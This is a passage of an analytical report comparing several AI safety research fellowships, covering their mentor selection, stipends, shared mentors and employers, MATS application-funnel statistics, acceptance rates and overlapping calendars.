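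Admitting fellows before matching them with mentors works well for applicants whose expertise doesn't fit any mentor's existing plans. ERA especially encourages professionals from security, law and economics who want to apply what they already know to AI. A mentor advertising a machine learning project would have little reason to pick a competition lawyer, but ERA can admit the lawyer and then look for a suitable mentor. Carson Ezell, a fellow in summer 2024, praised ERA for the freedom to explore ideas autonomously. ERA selected this testimonial for its own site, but it fits the program's design.

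ERA risks admitting someone it can't match well with a mentor. Offers for the winter round were due in the autumn, which leaves some weeks or months to find a mentor before January. A fellow who accepts still has to trust ERA's choice, since they aren't applying to work with a named mentor.

ERA's location in Cambridge gives it some access to university researchers, and some of its mentors come from the university. Others work at GovAI, RAND, UK AISI and the large AI companies. LASR has also had a supervisor from the University of Cambridge, so the city may affect whom fellows meet informally more than who can mentor them.

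ERA offers its top fellows full-time, funded positions of six months or more through a program called Research Scholars, but doesn't say what share of fellows get one. In its latest call, ERA began describing the fellowship as a "research and entrepreneurship programme", but the tracks and benefits it lists are still those of a research fellowship.

### Pivotal and mentor-first selection

Pivotal used to select fellows before finding them mentors, much as ERA does. Pivotal reports that its 2024 program lasted nine weeks and had 15 fellows. For its cohort in the third quarter of 2025, it switched to recruiting mentors first. It chose researchers working on important open questions who had specific ideas for how a fellow could contribute, then asked people to apply to one or more of these mentors. Pivotal expected this to produce projects that were well scoped from the first day.

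Under the old method, the fellow who worked on AI liability in early 2025 got a mentor only just before the program started and needed a third of it to narrow the question. Mentors now agree to take part, and usually have project ideas, before applications open. Even two weeks saved would be more than a fifth of the program.

Mentor-first selection has its own drawbacks. Applicants have to judge which mentor's research is promising, which is hard for newcomers. LASR sets aside week 0 to teach this skill. A strong candidate can also lose to a stronger one who wants the same mentor, while another mentor takes someone weaker. Applying to several mentors reduces this risk but takes more work. An applicant with an unusual idea may find no listed mentor who wants to supervise it.

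Pivotal seems to have understood this last problem. In the same 2025 call, it still let people ask to be matched but "highly" recommended that they also apply to ERA. Organizations rarely send applicants to a close rival in their own advertisements, so the recommendation suggests that Pivotal saw ERA as serving people whom its own new method would serve badly. Pivotal's leadership knew ERA well, since one of its directors had worked there. The two programs may still compete, because Pivotal told these people to apply to ERA as well, not instead, and it gave up little by sharing applicants it was no longer mainly looking for.

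The current process puts even more weight on the match between applicant and mentor. Häberli, Tilman and colleagues (2026), in *Pivotal Research Fellowship applications are open (deadline May 3)*, advise applicants that a good fit with a particular mentor can often matter more than their general background. Applicants fill in one main form and a separate section for each mentor. Shortlisted applicants then record a short video interview, do a mentor-specific task and have a personal interview. Fellows meet their mentor and a research manager each week.

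Most Pivotal fellows have one outside mentor and their own project, but they can sometimes work with someone else. Harvard Career Services' *Pivotal Research AI Safety Research Fellow Senior Research Fellow* lists both independent and collaborative projects. LASR doesn't give fellows the option of working alone.

### From nine weeks to fifteen

Extensions have changed Pivotal's program almost as much as its selection method has. In *9+ weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* (November 2025), Häberli and Tilman reported that about 70% of recent fellows had stayed on with full funding, for up to six months. The following April, Häberli and colleagues reported that about 90% of extensions in the latest cohort were accepted. These figures don't necessarily show growth, because the first is a share of all recent fellows and the second is presumably a share of those who applied to stay.

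Most Pivotal fellows were already spending more than nine weeks on their research. For the round beginning on January 18, 2027, Pivotal advertises a program of at least 15 weeks. Before any extension, this is the longest of the three British programs, whereas Pivotal's had for years been one of the shortest. The change also removes some of the uncertainty for fellows, who previously had to plan for nine weeks while hoping for eight months.

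Pivotal planned its separate Frontier Biodefense Fellowship for August 3 to October 2, 2026, with at least 20 fellows at LISA. Pivotal uses "biodefense" to mean the systems that protect people once prevention has failed, such as early outbreak detection, protective equipment and medical treatments. Mentors come from organizations such as Blueprint Biosecurity and SecureBio. Fellows get the same £6,000 to £8,000 as in the AI program, but extensions last at most two months.

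The new fellowship is broader than the AI one in some ways. Pivotal encourages group projects and wants people who can run things as well as researchers, because it thinks much of the work in biodefense isn't research. It expects its AI fellowship model to transfer well to this field, but the new program has no track record yet, and a nine-week project that needs laboratory work could be much harder to finish than one that needs only a computer.

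### The programs side by side

The terms below are for the latest rounds, which are winter 2027 for LASR, ERA and MATS, and September 2026 for Astra. Pivotal's stipend is from its nine-week program in summer 2026.

| | LASR Labs | ERA | Pivotal | Astra | MATS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | LISA, London | Cambridge | LISA, London | Constellation, Berkeley; LISA for UK-based fellows | Berkeley and London |
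| Length | 13 weeks | 10 weeks; 6 months or more extra for top fellows | At least 15 weeks from January 2027, previously 9 plus up to 6 months | About five months | 12 weeks, plus 6 to 12 months for most fellows |
| Agenda | Technical safety | Technical safety, governance, technical governance | Technical safety, governance, technical governance, AI and biology | Empirical research; strategy and governance | Mainly technical safety; also biosecurity and founding organizations |
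| Unit of work | One paper per team of three or four | A fellow's project with a matched mentor | Usually one project per fellow | A project agreed with a mentor | A fellow's project with a mentor |
| Selection | Admission, then choice of project and team | Admission, then matching with a mentor | Application to named mentors | Admission to a stream, then pairing with a mentor | Application to mentors' streams |
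| Pay | £15,000 in total | £10,000 in total | £6,000 or £8,000 in total, plus £2,000 for housing if moving to London | $8,400 a month | $6,400 a month, plus housing |

MATS's selection method is closest to Pivotal's. The MATS document *Sebastian Oehm*, for example, describes for applicants Oehm's interest in mentoring work on drugs made from peptides (short chains of amino acids) that could help in a biological emergency. Oehm also mentored for Pivotal's biodefense fellowship.

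Applicants who compare programs through a directory should check each program's own call for applications. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) gives MATS's stipend as $1,250 a week, roughly $1,000 a month less than MATS advertises for winter 2027. The directory dates from November 2026 but still lists January 2026 as Astra's latest cohort.

### Which differences have lasted

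LASR's most durable difference from similar programs is its use of teams, which it had in 2023 and has kept in every call for applications since. In each of five calls from 2024 to 2026, LASR named MATS, PIBBSS, Pivotal and ERA as similar programs and offered teamwork and an academic paper as reasons to choose LASR. It now also promotes training in research judgment and in using AI to automate research, but other programs could copy that training more easily than they could reorganize all their projects around teams.

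LASR has also kept its technical focus. ERA and Pivotal have become more alike since narrowing their main fellowships to AI, and both now have fellows in technical safety, governance and technical governance.

Pay has been moving toward a common level. LASR's 2024 call for applications offered travel expenses and weekday meals but mentioned no stipend. By spring 2025 LASR was offering £11,000, and it raised this by more than a third for winter 2027. Its fellows now get about £1,150 a week, compared with £1,000 at ERA. Pivotal paid £5,000 for nine weeks in 2025 and now pays £670 to £890 a week, or £890 to £1,110 including housing money for fellows who move to London. Visa support has become similar as well. In 2024 LASR expected fellows to get their own visas and offered letters of recommendation if needed, but it now supports them through a government exchange scheme.

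The gap in program length has narrowed less consistently. LASR has added only a week since 2024, while Pivotal has gone from three weeks shorter than LASR to at least two weeks longer. ERA has the shortest core program, but like Pivotal and MATS it can fund some fellows for at least another half year. LASR doesn't advertise an extension, though many of its alumni continue working with their supervisors.

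LASR and Pivotal fellows work in the same building and can meet the same visitors, while ERA's fellows work elsewhere. If most mentoring happens online, as Pivotal's organizers expected when they moved, a fellow's city affects whom they meet more than how well they are supervised.

Satisfaction scores don't help in choosing between the programs. When asked how likely they were to recommend their program, LASR's 2024 fellows gave it 9.25 out of 10 and Pivotal's gave it 9.33. Pivotal's more recent score is 9.1. Häberli and colleagues themselves warn that such scores are easy to game and don't measure the value of the research.

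Until 2025 both Pivotal and ERA matched fellows with mentors after admission, and an applicant interested in AI governance would have seen little difference between them except the city. The two programs now select fellows differently, which gives that applicant a practical reason to prefer one. A lawyer with a question about AI liability can rule out LASR, then read Pivotal's list of mentors. If nobody on it works on liability, ERA is the better choice. A machine learning engineer has more options, because all five programs in the table take technical people, and may care more about whether to work in a team and how many months to commit.

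## Mentor lists: how far the programs share advisers

When a prospective applicant asked in autumn 2023 why anyone would choose Astra over MATS, Constellation replied that the two programs shared a few advisors but that most were different. Ryan Kidd, now one of MATS's two executive directors, named four established alignment researchers who would mentor in both: Buck Shlegeris, Ethan Perez, Evan Hubinger and Owain Evans. MATS had 15 mentors the summer before, so if it had about as many that winter, roughly a quarter of them were also mentoring for Astra. The two cohorts ran in the same months, so the four had to divide their time between the programs.

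Kidd thought Astra was clearly better for four kinds of applicant. MATS had no AI governance mentors that winter, while Astra had Daniel Kokotajlo, Richard Ngo and staff from Open Philanthropy and ARC Evals, a group that tested models for dangerous abilities and later became METR. Astra also had Open Philanthropy's Ajeya Cotra, Tom Davidson and Lukas Finnveden for broad questions about how AI might change the world. Applicants could work on evaluations with ARC Evals only at Astra, which also offered Rob Long as a mentor in AI ethics. Kidd claimed that MATS had more staff support, a wider range of research, an extension and a large alumni network. Kidd had an obvious interest in promoting MATS, so the concessions to Astra are more credible than these claims.

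The readers who found Astra's choice of advisors narrow thought it favored Paul Christiano's school of alignment research. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the parent of ARC Evals. One reader named researchers outside that school, including John Wentworth, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who work on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and pursue goals. This reader only partly agreed with the complaint, because there were very few such researchers and they might not have been free to advise. Constellation said it might add more advisors. It also said a few had chosen not to appear on its website, so the readers were judging an incomplete list, though they were probably right about which way it leaned.

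Demski was a MATS mentor in summer 2026. But Kidd has said that MATS's mentors have shifted from theoretical toward empirical work, so an applicant with the same complaint might now have it about both programs.

MATS has also filled the gaps that Kidd admitted in 2023. It has a policy and governance track, and *Apply to MATS 9.0*, the call for its winter 2026 cohort, advertised Richard Ngo as a mentor. Tom Davidson was on the mentor list for the same cohort. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* listed METR among the mentors' employers, and MATS has several biosecurity mentors from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, is MATS's mentor for questions about the moral status of AI systems, which Rob Long studies. It is now much harder for applicants to choose between MATS and Astra by subject, as they could in 2023.

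### People on more than one list

The best list of MATS mentors is in MATS's *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, which lists 46 confirmed mentors for winter 2026. That list was provisional, and MATS later advertised Ngo, Sam Bowman and Nicholas Carlini, who were not on it, for the same cohort. Constellation refers applicants for Astra's September 2026 cohort to the mentors listed on its website. LASR Labs has named 12 supervisors across its winter and summer 2026 cohorts.

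The other two programs are harder to compare. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists 27 mentors from 2023 and 2024 combined. Pivotal's calls for applications describe its mentors by employer, so a count of names includes few of them.

| Programs | People who have mentored, or been listed as mentors, in both |
|---|---|
| MATS and Astra | Joe Benton, Jan Betley, Romeo Dean, Owain Evans, Tomek Korbak, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Jake Mendel, Buck Shlegeris, Julian Stastny |
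| MATS and ERA | Gary Abel, Stephen Casper, Alan Chan, Jesse Hoogland, Tomek Korbak |
| Astra and ERA | Ashwin Acharya, Tomek Korbak |
| LASR Labs and ERA | Robert Kirk |
| MATS and Pivotal | Sebastian Oehm |

That makes 17 people, of whom only Korbak appears in three programs. Eight of the ten mentors shared by MATS and Astra are on MATS's winter 2026 list, where they make up about one in six of the 46 mentors. Of the other two, Mendel has a mentor page on MATS's site, and Stastny is in the March 2026 copy of the directory in Longterm Wiki's *MATS Program Mentor Directory*. Abel and Oehm are biosecurity researchers whose biographies mention their work for a second program.

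MATS and Astra share more mentors than they did in 2023, but probably a smaller proportion, because MATS now has so many more. Shlegeris and Evans are still on both lists. Perez has left Astra's list and now mentors for MATS and Anthropic's fellowship. Samuel Marks and Sara Price also mentor for both of those programs, so at least three of the 11 people in MATS's Anthropic stream have also been listed for the company's program. Only one of the 11, Joe Benton, is on Astra's list.

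None of LASR's 12 supervisors is among MATS's 46. The overlaps with ERA are mostly between different years, and they seem to reflect people moving through their careers more than two programs wanting the same person. Korbak and Chan were still PhD students when they mentored for ERA in 2023. Kirk was finishing a PhD while working at UK AISI when ERA listed him in 2024, and he supervised for LASR in winter 2026.

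Lifland and Dean were fellows in Astra's first cohort, and two years later both were on the mentor lists of MATS and Astra. Felix Hofstätter similarly went from participant to supervisor at LASR. So a fellowship takes up mentors' time but may also produce new mentors a couple of years later, for itself and for its rivals.

### Employers on more than one list

The programs have far more mentor employers in common than individual mentors. The table below uses the employers that MATS advertised for its summer and autumn 2026 cohorts, Astra for September 2026, and LASR for its 2026 cohorts, along with those Häberli and Tilman gave for Pivotal's early 2026 cohort. ERA's employers come from its *About the Fellowship*, which covers the program as it now stands. Where a program named a mentor but no employer, the table uses the mentor's known employer.

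| Employer | Programs with mentors from it |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | MATS, Pivotal, LASR Labs, ERA |
| UK AISI | MATS, Pivotal, LASR Labs, ERA |
| Anthropic | MATS, Astra, LASR Labs, ERA |
| RAND | MATS, Astra, ERA |
| GovAI | MATS, Pivotal, ERA |
| Redwood Research | MATS, Astra, Pivotal |
| OpenAI | MATS, ERA |
| Apollo Research | MATS, LASR Labs |
| Coefficient Giving | MATS, Astra |
| AI Futures Project | MATS, Astra |
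| FAR.AI | Pivotal, LASR Labs |
| University of Cambridge | LASR Labs, ERA |

At least 12 employers supply mentors to two or more of the five programs, and ten of those employers supply mentors to MATS. The true number is probably higher, because each program advertises only a partial list of its mentors' employers, signaled by "and more" or "such as".

Two programs can draw mentors from the same large employer without competing for the same people. Callum McDougall and Bartosz Cywinski of Google DeepMind have supervised for LASR while their colleague Neel Nanda mentored for MATS, and none of them had to work for both programs. At a small organization, sharing an employer is almost the same as sharing individual mentors. Larsen, Lifland and Dean all work at the AI Futures Project, and all three are on the mentor lists of both MATS and Astra. If one of them stopped mentoring, both programs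 would lose a mentor.

When programs draw mentors from the same employer, that employer's decisions can also affect them all at once. Three of the nine supervisors in LASR's latest call work at UK AISI, on three different teams. If the institute told its staff to stop mentoring, LASR would lose a third of those supervisors, and MATS, Pivotal and ERA would lose mentors at the same time. An AI company could have a similar effect if it allowed its researchers to mentor only in its own fellowship.

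### When sharing a mentor costs a program something

Whether anyone loses out when programs share a mentor depends first on the mentor's hours. MATS now tells applicants to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, twice the half hour that a research manager in its London office described as the default. Arrangements vary by stream. In summer 2026 Demski planned an hour a week with each fellow, plus a two-hour group meeting that outside collaborators might attend. With two fellows, that takes four hours a week. If Demski could spare only four hours and gave one of the two places to a fellow from another program, MATS would have one place fewer.

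Arthur Conmy, another mentor that summer, planned a single weekly hour with all fellows together. An extra fellow adds almost nothing to the scheduled time, though Conmy also offered help between meetings, which takes more time with more fellows. Group meetings, like LASR's team supervision, make it easier for a researcher to mentor in a second program, as long as the second program's fellows can join the same meeting or work on the same paper, because two separate groups take twice as much time as one.

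Some mentors delegate part of their supervision. In MATS's *Autumn 2026*, a mentor who models pandemics offers 30 to 60 minutes a week and expects the fellow to work closely with a postdoc or PhD student from the same research group. That mentor could probably take fellows from two programs at once without much strain. Conmy's stream similarly helped Nanda by interviewing people Nanda couldn't take from his own selection round. Applicants who wanted a famous mentor got a chance with a less famous one in a related area, and neither mentor had to work more hours than planned.

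A mentor who wants to serve two programs in different seasons also has fewer gaps between cohorts than in 2024, when MATS ran twice a year and Astra only once. MATS's autumn 2026 cohort falls entirely within Astra's. Pivotal's summer cohort ran from June 29 to August 28, during MATS's summer cohort. All five programs will be running in January 2027.

Extensions can give a mentor overlapping commitments even when two programs run in different seasons. About three-quarters of MATS fellows continue into an extension, and they keep their mentors for at least another six months. Ten people appeared on both MATS's mentor list for January 2026 and Astra's for September. Those cohorts were far enough apart for a mentor to finish one before starting the other, but an extension from the January cohort would begin in the spring and last until at least October. A mentor with a fellow on extension would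 therefore be advising an Astra fellow at the same time.

Some of the ten may have agreed to work more hours at the expense of their own research, so MATS doesn't necessarily lose when one of its mentors joins Astra. In that case, the field loses some research, but neither program is worse off.

### Too few mentors, or too few good ones?

MATS accepted everyone who applied to mentor in summer 2022 and 27% of those who applied for winter 2026. Between those cohorts, mentor applications grew 2.2-fold a year, far faster than the number of fellows. These figures seem hard to reconcile with the common view that a shortage of mentors is what limits the field, and with employers' reports that senior researchers are scarce.

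The published numbers are fairly consistent. In MATS's *Summer 2025*, 57 of the 115 people who applied to mentor took part. At the stated growth rate, applications would reach about 170 half a year later, for winter 2026, and 27% of 170 is 46, exactly the number on the provisional list. The exact match is partly luck, since MATS added mentors later, but it suggests that about 125 people offered to mentor that winter and were turned down.

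One explanation is that most of the 125 weren't good enough. For an hour or two a week, a MATS mentor gets a full-time assistant whose stipend, housing and computing MATS pays for. That offer will attract people with little research experience, and more of them as the program becomes better known. In that case, applications could grow 2.2-fold every year while the number of people able to guide a beginner hardly changed.

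Another explanation is that MATS ran out of places. It had 98 fellows in summer 2025, or 1.7 per mentor. Doubling the number of mentors without adding fellows would have left some mentors, however good, with nobody to supervise.

The summer 2026 figures support the second explanation, at least in part. MATS had 100 mentors that summer, about twice as many as on its winter list. If applications kept growing at the same rate, around 250 people applied to be mentors and MATS accepted 40% of them. Either many good new candidates appeared within six months, or MATS could use the kind of people it had recently been rejecting. The comparison is imperfect because some of the 100 may have joined as members of a research team without applying separately. MATS also has not published ratings that would show whether the added mentors were as good as the earlier ones.

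There is also direct evidence that MATS has turned away mentors whose work it respects. A critic complained in late 2025 that MATS had dropped nearly all the mentors who worked on the real problems of alignment and replaced them with people working on easy ones. Kidd replied that the complaint referred to two mentors, and the critic agreed. According to Kidd, both did important research, and MATS's selection committee had found the decision tough. The committee included experts in the two mentors' field and considered feedback from past fellows. One of the two had seemed to want an engineering assistant more than a fellow to train. PIBBSS had given both a lot of support.

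So a rejected mentor can be a good researcher who doesn't suit the format, and can find help in another program. The critic's complaint also shows that people disagree about what standard mentors should meet. The critic called the original comment low-effort and later praised how well MATS is run, but still thought that the field, including MATS, was choosing the wrong problems. Someone with that view will think good mentors are very scarce, whatever the acceptance rate.

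Demand is also concentrated on a few mentors. Nanda has worked with about 60 MATS fellows. If nearly all of them finished the program, they make up close to a tenth of its 631 alumni, though some may have taken part only in a preliminary stage. More applicants for mentor positions would not give Astra or Pivotal a substitute for him.

Competent mentors are probably more plentiful than the talk of a bottleneck suggests, even if the best-known ones are still scarce. This helps the smaller programs. LASR needs perhaps half a dozen supervisors per cohort, so a few dozen suitable people among those MATS turned down would supply it for years. But MATS is already taking mentor applications for both winter and summer 2027, whereas LASR opened applications for its winter 2027 cohort before it had announced any supervisors. Mentors who plan early may therefore commit to MATS before LASR asks them.

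### Refusals and hours

Names shared between two mentor lists show mainly that some researchers have found time for both programs. A mentor who turns down Pivotal because MATS asked first appears only on MATS's list, so a count of shared names misses a clear case of competition. Competition can even lower the count. If every researcher had time for only one program, the programs would compete for each of them and their lists would have no names in common. The lack of overlap between LASR's supervisors and MATS's 46 mentors could mean that the two programs recruit from different circles, or that they want the same people and each person picks one.

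The programs could settle this by recording whom they invited, who declined and why. Constellation and MATS would learn the most from comparing these records, because they share the most mentors, and many of those mentors live near Berkeley and could easily work with either program.

Mentor lists also count every mentor equally, though their commitments vary widely. At ARC, a MATS fellow meets a mentor for at least an hour a week and often for two or three. In the Anthropic stream, researchers pitch projects in the first week, and whoever pitched a chosen project becomes its primary mentor. Others join as co-mentors, and some attend meetings only when needed. In summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood, OpenAI and elsewhere could pitch projects. A researcher whose pitch nobody chose might have spent an afternoon on MATS, while one with three fellows might have spent a day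 a week on it until the following spring.

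## Application records: how many people compete for how many places

MATS received 2,203 applications for its summer 2026 cohort and made 126 offers. No other program in this group has published such a full application record. The figures come from 31 analyses that MATS (2026) generated from its internal records on May 10 to help plan selection for the autumn cohort.

The analyses are unsigned and are on a separate website from MATS's own. They mention a Sanyu noticing a fault in the application form, and MATS's staff page *Sanyu Rajakumar* identifies Rajakumar as the program manager who runs its applications. The counts are very probably genuine, but the commentary needs checking against the tables. According to the commentary, for example, applicants interested in computing infrastructure advanced at higher rates than empirical researchers at most stages, but the table beside it shows them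 advancing at lower rates at every stage.

### From 2,203 applications to 126 offers

Applicants first described their background and motivation and chose one or more research tracks. A language model then removed only 212 of them, for clearly falling short of a minimum standard.

At the second stage, a language model scored the remaining applications against set criteria. On the empirical track, which covers experimental machine learning research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical ability 35% and soft skills 15%. MATS cut the research score by up to 40% if an applicant's experience was far from the work of the streams they wanted. A physicist with an excellent publication record could therefore score lower than someone with a more modest record in AI safety. This stage removed 1,187 people, more than any other stage.

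The survivors applied to particular streams, whose mentors could set a test or hold an interview before ranking the people they wanted. Only 189 people appeared on any stream's ranking. MATS offered places to 126 of them and put the other 63 on a waiting list. The totals below are from MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?*

| Point reached | People | Share of all applicants | Share of the row above |
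|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | |
| Passed the first stage | 1,991 | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Reached the third stage | 804 | 36.5% | 40.4% |
| Got a test, an interview or a ranking from a stream | 519 | 23.6% | 64.6% |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 8.6% | 36.4% |
| Got an offer | 126 | 5.7% | 66.7% |

Mentors rejected 76% of the applicants who reached them, a larger share than the 60% that the scoring system removed at the second stage. An applicant at the third stage had about a 16% chance of an offer. Another analysis counts 1,059 people at that stage, which would lower the chance to 12%, but it does not explain why its count differs.

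Offer rates also varied by subject. About 6.4% of people who chose the empirical track got an offer, compared with 5.4% in technical governance, 5.2% in theory, 3.8% in policy and strategy, and 2.2% in computing infrastructure. Many people chose several tracks, so someone counted under policy may have gotten an offer for a different one. Even so, MATS's overall rate of 5.7% was probably higher than a policy specialist's chances.

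### Whether an earlier fellowship helps

The MATS records can't settle whether fellows from LASR Labs or Pivotal do especially well when they apply to MATS, a pattern that would suggest the smaller programs feed the larger one. Because of the fault in the form, applicants who said they had done a research program saw the follow-up questions meant for people who had taken a course, and vice versa. MATS therefore considers most of its data on which programs people had attended unreliable.

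MATS's *B3 — Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* tests whether applicants who reported more kinds of AI safety activity were more successful. The number of kinds scored 0.525 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect prediction. This count treats one online course the same as one full-time fellowship, so the low score doesn't mean that earlier fellowships are useless.

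References are a closer substitute, because former fellows can usually name a mentor who works in the field. MATS's *B4 — Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* reports that streams ranked 19.6% of applicants with a referee at an AI safety organization and 7.2% of those without one. But some of the first group already worked at such organizations, and others may have had good referees because they were already good researchers.

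Earlier training is known for one small group, 23 applicants whom Neel Nanda had already trained. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 13 of them (57%) got a ranking. The figure for all empirical applicants who reached the third stage was 19%. But Nanda had originally picked these people and runs a separate selection process, so some of the rankings may have been Nanda's own.

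People who had applied to MATS before also did better. MATS's *B8 — Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that they made up about a quarter of applicants and that streams ranked 15.2% of them, compared with 6.2% of first-timers. Returning applicants may have improved or learned how to fill in the form, or the weakest may have given up after their first rejection. In any case, the admission rate for one cohort understates the chance that someone willing to reapply will eventually get in.

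### How one cohort can have two acceptance rates

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025, it accepted 4.3% of those who submitted the first stage of the application, or about 7% of those who completed every stage.

With 98 fellows that summer, the number of first-stage applicants works out to about 2,280. MATS's *C7 — How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* lists 1,454 completed applications for the same cohort, so more than a third of the people who started didn't finish. It lists 2,210 completed applications for summer 2026, before MATS removed seven duplicates.

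If the totals for summer 2025 and summer 2026 count the same thing, applications grew by 52% while the number of fellows grew by 22%, from 98 to 120, and the acceptance rate fell from about 7% to under 6%. But the 2026 total may be closer to a count of first-stage applicants. It includes at least 200 people who passed the first stage without supplying a reference that MATS could categorize, and MATS collects references at the second stage. Compared with the 2,280 people who started applying in 2025, the pool shrank slightly and the acceptance rate rose from 4.3% to 5.7%. This second comparison is probably fairer, though neither is exact. Whether MATS became more competitive over that year therefore depends on which applicants are counted.

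Less precise figures also fit this range. MATS tells prospective applicants that it selects about 4–7%. yeedrag (2025), who applied for the winter 2026 cohort, reports in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* having heard that the rate was 8%. MATS had 1,296 completed applications for that cohort, so 8% would be about 104 people.

Pivotal reports a lower acceptance rate than MATS. Its *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimated the rate at about 3.5% in late 2025. The following spring, Pivotal said the rate was typically around 3%, for a cohort of about 25, which would mean some 800 applicants for the summer 2026 round. Pivotal doesn't say whether it counts unfinished applications, and including them could account for much of the gap between its rate and MATS's.

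Astra, LASR Labs and ERA haven't published their acceptance rates or how many people apply. ERA interviews about the top fifth of its applicants, so its acceptance rate must be below about 20%, but that limit is too loose to be useful.

### Have the odds become worse?

Pivotal's rough guess was that acceptance rates across AI safety programs had stayed about the same for two years, because the programs had grown along with the interest in them. It was replying to a reader of its post in late 2025 who had the impression that fellowships were getting more competitive every year. Pivotal also guessed that the very best applicants might have become more exceptional, but that the last person admitted was probably no stronger than before.

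Pivotal's example was its own growth from 15 places in 2024 to 38 in 2025. Much of that growth came from running two rounds instead of one, so the average round grew only from 15 places to 19. If the same people applied to both rounds, the second round improved their chance of getting in that year. But an unsuccessful applicant would have received two rejections, each from a process about as selective as before, and could easily have concluded that the field was becoming more competitive. The claim also requires applicant numbers, which Pivotal did not give.

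Evidence for the reader's view comes mostly from other periods or other kinds of program. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in 2022, taking about 30 fellows from a pool of fewer than 100. Nearly everyone agrees that getting in was easier then, and Pivotal's guess doesn't cover that year. The Future Impact Group, which runs another fellowship, was fairly open to beginners in 2023 and now accepts under 2% of applicants. That change overlaps with the two years Pivotal's guess covers, but it happened at only one program.

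MATS's mentor ratings offer some support for Pivotal's belief about the quality of admitted fellows. In each of the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026, mentors gave fellows an average of 7.2 to 7.5 out of 10 and rated around 25–35% of them highly. MATS's leadership had said publicly that such ratings were rising consistently, but MATS's own analysis contradicts this. The ratings are a crude test, because the mentors changed between cohorts and may have expected more from fellows over time.

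Pivotal's guess seems about right for the in-person programs between 2023 and 2025, and nobody has the data to say much more. Since then, MATS has gone from two cohorts a year to three. Unless the number of applicants per cohort has grown a lot, someone who applied to every MATS cohort in 2026 had a better chance of getting into one than someone who did the same in 2025.

### Five programs that all accept 3%

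Even if every program calculated its acceptance rate the same way, the rates would be a poor guide to competition for places across programs, because people can apply to several. Suppose 2,000 people all apply to the same five programs, each with 60 places. Each program admits 3% of its applicants, but the five have 300 places in total, so 15% of the people get in if nobody takes two.

Now suppose each program attracts a different 2,000 people. Every program still reports a 3% acceptance rate, but there are now 10,000 applicants for the same 300 places, so only 3% of them succeed, a fifth of the share in the first case. The programs also no longer compete with each other for applicants, as they did when they were all choosing from the same people.

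The truth must lie somewhere in between, but the amount of overlap is unknown. Constellation has handled applications for both Astra and Anthropic's fellowship, so it could measure part of the overlap by counting the people who applied to both. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) mentions that a shared database of rejected applicants is being prepared. If enough programs contribute to it, it could show how many different people submitted all these applications.

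### Offers people turn down

Declined offers would be a more direct sign of competition between programs than acceptance rates. In the first case, where 2,000 people apply to all five programs, if the programs rank them identically, each sends its first 60 offers to the same 60 people. If those people divide evenly, each program gets 12 acceptances and offers its remaining 48 places to the next 48 people, who also hold five offers each. By the time every place is full, each program has made 300 offers and 240 people have turned it down.

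If the programs instead chose independently of one another, the first 300 offers would go to about 283 different people, and only about 17 offers would be declined. With the same applicants, the share of declined offers could therefore range from about 6% to 80%, depending on how much the programs agree about who is best.

None of the programs publishes how many offers people declined, or why. The closest data is in MATS's *B2 — Stream–applicant matching*, which covers the 108 people who accepted a place for summer 2026. MATS had made 126 offers, so 18 people (14%) had not accepted when it ran the analysis. At most 18 had gone to a rival fellowship, since some may have been undecided, had visa trouble or taken a job.

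That is a small loss for a program whose applicants have so many alternatives. MATS may still overlap substantially with the other programs. It is the best known of the nonprofit ones, so people with two offers may usually choose it and decline Pivotal, ERA or LASR. A program can also lose applicants before making them an offer, if they hear from another program first and withdraw.

The mentor preferences in the same records suggest something similar. Only 40 of the 108 people accepted a place in their first-choice stream, and 24 went to a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Those 24 either had no better offer elsewhere or preferred MATS with a lower-choice mentor to another program. MATS could ask them which it was, and their answers would reveal a lot about competition.

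### What the calendars rule out

Program dates give firmer evidence of competition, since nobody can do two full-time fellowships at once. Two programs can share an application deadline without competing for the same fellow if they run at different times.

| Program | Deadline in 2026 | Dates of the program |
|---|---|---|
| ERA, summer | April 12 | July 6 to September 11 |
| Pivotal, summer | May 3 | June 29 to August 28 |
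| Astra | May 3 | September to February 2027 |
| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | May 3 | September 14 to February 5, 2027 |
| MATS, autumn | June 7 | September 28 to December 4 |

Constellation, OpenAI and Pivotal all closed applications on May 3. Anyone applying to all three had to prepare the applications in the same few weeks, and the time required could easily have made them skip one. But Pivotal's fellowship finished before the other two began, so a person who got into both Pivotal and Constellation's Astra fellowship could have spent the summer in London and the autumn in Berkeley, giving up only the chance of an extension at Pivotal. Even ERA's summer fellowship, whose dates are in C2D3's *ERA*, ended three days before OpenAI's started.

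Astra, OpenAI's fellowship and MATS's autumn cohort all ran from late September to early December, so anyone with offers from two of them had to refuse one. All three could place technical fellows in Berkeley. MATS's later deadline gave people five more weeks to apply to MATS.

More programs overlap in January 2027. LASR Labs, ERA, Pivotal and MATS all start between January 11 and 19 and last at least ten weeks, so no one can do more than one of them. Astra and OpenAI fellows who stay until their programs end in February can't join any of the four.

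When programs overlap this much, the order in which they make offers matters. ERA planned its last interviews for early October, while LASR Labs said it would send offers in November. If ERA made offers soon after its interviews and wanted quick answers, a technical applicant might have had to accept or refuse before knowing whether LASR would make them an offer. ERA could then recruit someone who preferred LASR. Making offers earlier would be an easy way to compete for applicants, but if every program did it, applicants would just have to decide with less information.

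The programs may share dates without having set out to compete. January and summer starts suit students and people changing jobs, and a program that began in March to avoid its rivals might get fewer applicants. Whatever the reason for the overlap, someone with two offers has to choose between them.

The programs could reduce this conflict without cooperating closely. If LASR or ERA moved its winter round to April, people could do one after the other, or apply to the second if the first rejected them. But the same supervisors and desks may not be free in April.

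### Places that stay empty

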